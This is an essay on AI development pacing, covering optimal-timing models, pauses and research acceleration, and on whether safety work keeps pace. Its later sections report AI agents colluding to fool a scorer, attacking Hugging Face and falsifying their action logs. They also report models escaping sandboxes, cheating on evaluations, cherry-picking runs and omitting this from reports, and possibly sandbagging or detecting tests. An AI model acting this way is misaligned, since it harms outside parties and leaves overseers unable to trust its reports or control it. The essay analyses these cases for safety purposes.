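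### How the argument has fared since 2023

Gan cites research showing that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, it would have grown more than a hundredfold between early 2023 and September 2026. Developers have used up much of the room they had in 2023 to increase spending, which leaves less room for a sudden jump and less to gain from speeding up further. One researcher who accepts much of the argument thinks faster progress was probably helpful until about GPT-3, in 2020, and harmful afterwards.

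Altman's hope for easier coordination has fared worse. In the LessWrong discussion, one critic thought OpenAI had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder by releasing ChatGPT, which intensified the race. Another asked why someone worried about an overhang would be raising money to make more AI chips. At that time, people in the debate still spoke of the US leading China by several years. By 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, put the leading country only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Coordination among American companies looks more promising, given how quickly their heads endorsed pacing that September.

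*Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with other labs. Days later, he said publicly that pacing would mean slower progress but would be "well worth this cost" (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, 2026). Before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, OpenAI now prepares a written argument that the training will be safe. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on November 30 Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people.

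Moving quickly at first and slowing down near the end is consistent with Altman's original plan. In his 2023 essay, he already said that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects might agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. Nobody can tell whether the early speed made the later stages slower or safer, because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

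Slowing down now could also create the overhang that Altman warned about. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause while their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen position. If it waited two years to resume, it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond.

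Limiting the chips as well would avoid this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and leaves no stockpile for a later jump. The model assumes, however, that AI can't set off runaway progress by improving software alone.

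## When is extra time worth most?

In Gan's model of pauses, trading time now for time during the takeoff makes sense only if a month then is worth about two months now. The main reason to think it is worth that much is that safety researchers need advanced models to study.

Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. Amodei dismisses a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could hardly deceive, cheat or hack, but calls those of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they now gained an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment.

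In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives two examples of safety methods that grew out of work on capability. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was essential to the early AI assistants. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, or checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI rewards the outcome but tries not to train the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Nobody could have tested this kind of monitoring on models that didn't reason in writing.

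Neither method required AGI, though. Each became possible once AI reached a certain level of capability. That is as much a reason to spend longer at each level as to move quickly to the next.

Lessons from today's models may also not apply to more capable ones. Tom Reed summarizes a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution. According to Reed, Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman. If only systems close to that transition can provide the evidence, extra time is worth most when people have such systems and still control them.

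### Work that needs an early start

Some preparation needs no advanced model, including much theoretical research and most work on laws and institutions. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Some projects pay off mainly if the date is late:

- Outreach to high school and college students, who need years to become researchers.
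- Support for candidates for state or junior national offices, who may later win more influential ones.
- Building up AI safety research in China, which would take a long time and matters more if China has caught up by then.

Money, staff and knowledge also accumulate. The effective altruism movement, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. Nobody could achieve that growth in a few months at the end, however good the models were by then.

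Forethought's estimates suggest that delay helps only up to a point. Assuming AI doesn't take over, it estimates that the future would be 30–50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize extreme power. But it estimates that the future would also be 55–90% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2045, mainly because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence by 2045. These figures are judgments, and a reader with different political expectations would get different ones.

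### The comparison with surgery

Delay also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure most of the diseases that kill them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs these deaths against the risk from AI. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. The patient may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it. Waiting for a better surgeon might help, but the patient could die first.

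Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability x. It raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

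This holds whenever x is below 97%. The threshold is that high mostly because of the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

### How long to wait

In practice, people could also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom's next model assumes that the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by the same fraction every year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The launch date that gives the longest life expectancy is:

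t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now.

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting at first lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.1 percentage points a year. But 2.5% of people die each year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. After a small correction for deaths that would have happened anyway, the loss from waiting is 1.9 points a year. The benefit is only slightly larger, and it shrinks as the risk falls. The two are equal after eight months, when the risk is 18.6%, so that is the best time to launch.

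Bostrom's tables show how the answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 20% initial risk, falling 10% a year | 8 months |
| Initial risk of 5% | None |
| Initial risk of 50% | 9.4 years |
| Initial risk of 80% | 13.8 years |
| Risk falls 1% a year | None |
| Risk falls 50% a year | 2.6 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | None |
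| The same again, and each extra year of life adds less value | 1.1 years |

The initial risk has the most effect on how long to wait before launch. Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the wait, because people have little reason to wait if the risk hardly falls, and needn't wait long if it falls quickly. Discounting future years lengthens the wait in the example because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. But if life after the launch is much better, someone who discounts future years wants it to start sooner.

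The figure of 1,400 years has little effect on the timing, though some readers called it arbitrary. If people could expect to live a million years after the launch, the best wait in the example would fall only from eight months to five.

The death rate before the launch matters far more, and Bostrom's figure is too high for short delays. His model applies a rate of 2.5% from the start, which matches an average of 40 years left to live, but most people's risk of death is low now and rises as they age. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter because today's population will age in the meantime, but it would still be years rather than months.

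### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom also considers what happens if safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers could then examine the real system, test it in confinement and use it in their work. They would make the easiest discoveries first, so progress would later slow again.

In one version, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. Measured by the proportion of the risk removed, each month in the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives is worth about 23 months before it, and each month in the following year is worth nearly six. Both figures are far above the break-even point of two in Gan's model.

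If an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk, these rates give the following results:

| Course of action | Time of launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reach AGI in 5 years, pause for 9.4 months | 5.8 years from now | 9.4% |
| Reach AGI now, pause for 1.3 years | 1.3 years from now | 10.5% |
| Reach AGI in 5 years, don't pause | 5 years from now | 15.5% |
| Reach AGI now, don't pause | Now | 20% |

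If the pause is certain, reaching AGI early brings the benefits forward by four and a half years and adds only about one percentage point of risk. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then slowing down before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the pause never happens, moving quickly raises the risk from 15.5% to 20%.

A leading developer could pause on its own by using its lead for extra safety work. Bostrom likes this option because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he puts the current lead at only a few months. That might cover the first 3.6 months, which would reduce the risk from 20% to about 14%, but not the year of further progress after that. A longer pause would need a government order or an agreement between competitors. Bostrom lists many ways these could go wrong, including work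 moving into secret or military programs, a temporary ban becoming permanent, or an overhang building up. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good.

Bostrom chose the rates of safety progress for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The burst of safety progress after AGI is also uncertain. In Pachocki's examples, new opportunities for safety research came with successive generations of models, and Amodei thinks the current generation already offers plenty. If much of the burst is already under way, there is less reason to hurry to AGI and more reason to slow down now.

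In reality, nobody would know the starting risk either. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which it could be anything from 1% to 99% and researchers run tests during the pause. They launch when the results are good enough, rather than on a date chosen in advance. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, good results justify an earlier launch, so testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

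### If medicine improves without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is weaker if people can live much longer without superintelligence. Suppose other medical advances reduce the death rate to 1/1,400 a year just as AGI arrives. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause in the five-year scenario rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If war or engineered diseases doubled the death rate instead, the best pause with an initial risk of 20% would fall from 9.4 to 3.6 months.

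In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that Bostrom modeled safety progress in great detail but never estimated how likely such medical advances were. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that longevity research had moved slowly so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that this was another reason to pause as late as possible.

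The risk of waiting also varies from person to person. Someone who is old or gravely ill may not live to see a later launch, while a healthy young person can wait more safely. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. But he assumes in his calculations that everyone would get the longer life, and another commenter pointed out that the rich, or a single country, might keep the treatments for themselves.

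### Whose interests count?

Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people alive today, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. This assumption affects the answer more than most of the numbers do. One LessWrong commenter reran the model, assuming that people today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 20% risk, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6%, and people alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 more years on average. They lose so little because life expectancy changes slowly around the date that maximizes it.

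The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes several objections:

- Many people care about future generations, but the paper leaves them out.
- It measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Häggström expects that most people, offered the chance to live to 1,000, would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange.
- It doesn't mention consent, although Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.
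- By adopting a limited viewpoint, Bostrom can disown conclusions that politicians may nevertheless follow.

Bostrom answered similar objections on LessWrong. He wrote that he wouldn't endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, but that it may form part of a more complete view, so its implications are worth working out. He argued that concern for children favors a later launch, but that concern for parents favors an earlier one and the two may roughly cancel out. On consent, he argued that a patient who makes the final decision about surgery may still want someone to analyze the options. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

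Oliver Habryka, a critic on LessWrong, replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned as the paper does, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. He also complained that Bostrom states some conclusions without their conditions, such as the claim that surgery is "the appropriate analogy". That complaint seems fair, although Bostrom says that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself.

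Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could represent the share of humanity that the launch kills. On that reading, the simplest calculation treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to killing 97% of people for certain and letting the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrible, and the first is arguably worse because it might leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the calculation measures only life expectancy, not fairness, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead.

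### Shortening the dangerous period

Even people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival have a reason to consider moving faster. *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner that Bostrom summarizes, argues that humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people grow richer, they value extra safety more and extra consumption less, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth could therefore get humanity through the dangerous period sooner. Aschenbrenner later developed the argument with Philip Trammell.

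For example, a 1% risk of extinction every year for 50 years gives a total risk of 39%. If growth were twice as fast, the period might last 25 years. Even if the faster growth raised the yearly risk to 1.5%, the total would fall to 31%. But if it raised the yearly risk to 2% or more, the advantage would disappear.

AI may create this kind of yearly danger. Forethought suggests that engineered pandemics and wars between great powers could be especially likely in the years before superintelligence, which would be a reason to shorten that period. Pachocki considers defense against other people's AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though not an excuse for recklessness.

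The argument is weaker when the main danger comes from launching superintelligence. People face that risk once, and reaching superintelligence faster gives them less time to prepare. A model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom also summarizes, compares this single risk with the yearly risk of other catastrophes. In this model, waiting another year is worthwhile if the extra safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than that year's risk of some other catastrophe. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait would be about 8 years if other dangers had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, and 29 years if that chance were 0.1%.

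## What happens to control when AI speeds up its own development?

As AI systems take over more AI research, progress may speed up just when the systems are becoming more dangerous, leaving less time for safety work.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of it. Lermen (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity could design even better machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of this loop with a simple relation:

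rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

Effort is the amount and quality of work put into improving the system. Difficulty is how much effort each further improvement takes. While people do all the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy chips. Once AI does the research, every improvement to the AI also increases effort.

Suppose an AI becomes twice as capable and research effort doubles as a result. If the next improvements are no harder than the last, progress will be twice as fast, and if this continues, capability will grow exponentially. If they are twice as hard, progress will continue at its old pace. If they are four times as hard, it will slow to half that pace, even though AI is doing all the work. AI could therefore do a great deal of research without causing a takeoff. But we can't use this reasoning to predict whether a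 takeoff will happen, because we can measure difficulty only by seeing how much progress a given effort produces.

### Safety reviews and faster research

A company keeps developing new models during a safety review. If research runs three times as fast, the company makes what used to be nine months of progress during a three-month review. The reviewers would have to finish in one month to keep up as well as before.

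Outside reviews already lag behind AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claims about the models the company had on July 15, 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months after July 15. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, as METR estimates, the company would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

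The loop also has a brake. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, the whole can go at most five times faster, however fast the rest becomes. When AI speeds up the other four-fifths by a factor of s, the whole speeds up by:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

If AI automates the work that takes up four-fifths of development time, a tenfold speedup of that work makes development as a whole only about 3.6 times as fast. The remaining fifth limits the overall speedup to fivefold, however fast the automated work becomes. If AI learns to do half of that fifth too, the limit rises to tenfold.

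Human review of AI's work may be some of the work that AI can't speed up, so a company in a hurry has a reason to cut it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that automated research could make AI development harder to understand and control, and that companies have strong incentives to remove people from the process because automating first would give them an advantage. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

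### What the companies have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025.

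Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 3.1 workdays as "research output", but OpenAI measured running time. An agent that works for eight hours and achieves nothing still adds a full workday. The number of experiments rose partly because OpenAI had much more computing power. OpenAI expects progress to grow more slowly than these figures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. Agents do very little high-level planning, and more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

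Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026. The typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent answering it.

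Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more research eight times as much code would produce, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, research output in one standard economic model rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research. This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, for instance by letting researchers test more ideas instead of choosing them carefully.

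If code can't replace other work at all, even unlimited code would only double researchers' output, because they would still have to do the other half of the job. They would also have little use for more than twice as much code. On that assumption, much of the extra code at Anthropic must be worth less than the code people used to write.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to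 AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Readers can't judge for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

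In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two if progress has really doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

- Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
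- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labor.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labor has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess is that AI now multiplies it by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12.

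Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI's contribution would have to grow faster than the rising difficulty in Bostrom's relation, and one year of partly redacted data from one company isn't enough to establish that it will.

### Can AI carry out a whole research project?

AI is very good at research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

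Choosing a direction is harder to test. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But using only moments when the researcher chose badly favors the models, and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

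Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on entire research projects. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that it couldn't find the answers online, and asked the papers' authors to grade its work. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

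The agent understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own. But it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. In both projects, it gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and used less than half its budget. When AI reviewers criticized a paper, the agent added caveats instead of changing course. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults. Two projects are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

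In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique, giving each model 3,000 hours on a specialized chip. They compared the results with a method that people had recently invented, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how it made training much slower. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

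Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and picking those that scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still fell short of it.

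These failures are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic. If people choose the direction and AI does the engineering, research can go much faster even if AI can't do it alone. Anthropic argues that this may be enough, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The tests also become outdated quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

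### Could AI speed up alignment research equally?

OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, safety researchers will get as much done at each level of capability as they would have at the old pace.

AI might even help with the sequential work that hiring can't speed up. Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labor to a time warp in which a researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. A theoretical problem that needs 25 years of thought might then take two and a half years. The speedup wouldn't shorten an experiment that requires months of watching how people use a model.

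In an encouraging experiment, Anthropic asked AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A method scored 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. However, Anthropic notes that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and that people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

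Progress in much alignment research is hard to measure. A developer can easily test whether a change helps a model solve more mathematics problems, but not whether the model would behave well in a situation nobody has imagined, or when it believes no one is watching. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. This suggests that AI will become good at capability research before it becomes good at alignment research.

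Alignment research could fall behind capability research even if AI speeds up both. Suppose AI makes capability research three times as fast and alignment research twice as fast. In one year, capability research would make three years' worth of progress at the old pace, while alignment research would make only two.

Checking slows alignment research further. Suppose a study takes ten weeks to carry out and people need two more weeks to check it. If AI does the ten weeks' work in one, the study takes three weeks instead of twelve, which is only four times as fast. A capability study that an automatic test can check almost instantly would be about ten times as fast. Owen and Bye had to check everything their agents submitted, and they conclude that this reduces the value of using AI for research.

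Errors in safety research are also more dangerous than errors in capabilities research. If an AI exaggerates a gain in capability, the developer will probably notice when the new model disappoints, but nobody may notice a false report that a model is safe until the model does harm. The AI doing the research might also have bad aims and hide a flaw on purpose. Developers could look for signs of this in its chain of thought, but Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable.

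The contrast between the two kinds of research isn't absolute. In Owen and Bye's test, AI failed to invent a good training technique, even though this was capability research with a clear score. Parts of alignment research also have scores, as Anthropic's experiment shows, and researchers could design more. Companies can also decide where to direct their AI labor. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but prioritizes automating AI and alignment research. In the example above, a company could in principle keep alignment from falling behind by giving it 50% more labor, but only if the extra labor produced proportionally more results and people could check them all.

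## Has safety work kept up with capability so far?

If safety work has kept up with capability, newer models should behave well enough to make up for the greater damage they could do. Researchers should also be able to measure that behavior reliably, and testers should have enough time with each model before its release. In 2026, models improved on several tests of behavior but became harder to test.

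### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, meaning to keep them isolated from one another, and mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. They noticed other agents at work and began exchanging messages on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorized.

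About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent much of their effort trying to fool the program that scored their work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat and were inclined to help their peers.

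The agents also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsifications, all small. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, but people also use these records to find out what agents have done.

The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They didn't examine OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

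Other organizations had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

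The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including what motivated the agents.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that a swarm with the same faults but greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On this view, the danger can grow even if alignment doesn't get worse, because more capable systems can do more harm with the same faults. Amodei and other company heads therefore called for slower progress. Martin thinks the attack alarmed people in the industry because OpenAI had effectively lost control of its own technology.

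### Have models behaved better since then?

Developers often run a model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and measured how often its models used files or credentials from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did so in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 3.3%.

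That is a large improvement in five months, but total harm also depends on how often people use a model and how much damage each violation does. At these rates, Mythos 5.2 would commit slightly more violations than Mythos 5 if people gave it thirteen times as many tasks. Total harm would also rise slightly if use stayed the same but each violation did thirteen times as much damage.

Anthropic made a similar argument in April about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Overview*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that the model took destructive actions in 0.8% of cases, compared with 25% for a model two generations older. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but also the one that posed the greatest alignment risk, because a rare failure by a more capable model could do more damage.

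Models from more than one company have misbehaved in tests. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security tasks with clear rules. All five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests and warns that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. A model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. Cheating makes capability harder to measure, as well as alignment.

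A lower score can mean that a developer has fixed the cause of a fault, or only that it has trained the model not to do what the test looks for. Anthropic studied this difference in older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026). When researchers trained a model on cases that resembled a test, its score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits didn't. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better and cut the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Models also improved when trained on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

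The effects of some training methods carry over to new situations better than those of others. A fall in sandbox violations is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, unless researchers know how the developer achieved it.

### What if a model suspects a test?

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Earlier figures were much lower. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives about 29% for Mythos Preview. These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a precise trend, but the increase is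 large enough to matter.

A model that recognizes a test could behave well only because of the test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test scenarios and misbehaves in 1% of those. In the other 4%, it suspects nothing and misbehaves half the time. Its overall rate of misbehavior in the test is:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 50% ≈ 3%

A model that misbehaved in 3% of test cases could still misbehave half the time in ordinary use, if it never suspected a test there. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time whether or not it suspected a test would get the same test result. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the first model, but a low score can't rule that out.

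Researchers can change what a model believes about its situation and see whether it behaves differently. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made it do more covert harm, and that adding awareness made it do less. Some good test results therefore depend partly on the model suspecting a test. A model might also behave well in ordinary use because it suspects a test, but that safety would be fragile.

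A model that believes nothing is real could also be more reckless. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described the real internet as a simulation. A tester who sees a model attack a computer in a simulated network can't easily tell whether it would knowingly attack a real one.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model could also mislead testers by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities to appear less capable than it is. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside testers now need access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Without that access, they may soon find it hard to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

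AISI also studies monitoring, in which people or other AI systems watch what an agent does and try to stop it before it causes harm. In May, it predicted that AI systems would become harder to oversee unless developers took effective action. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." One such property is that a model's chain of thought reveals its plans.

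Even a thorough search of old records can miss serious events. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 records of security tests. The fourth, in which a Claude model broke into a real system, happened in January, but nobody knew about it until Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious.

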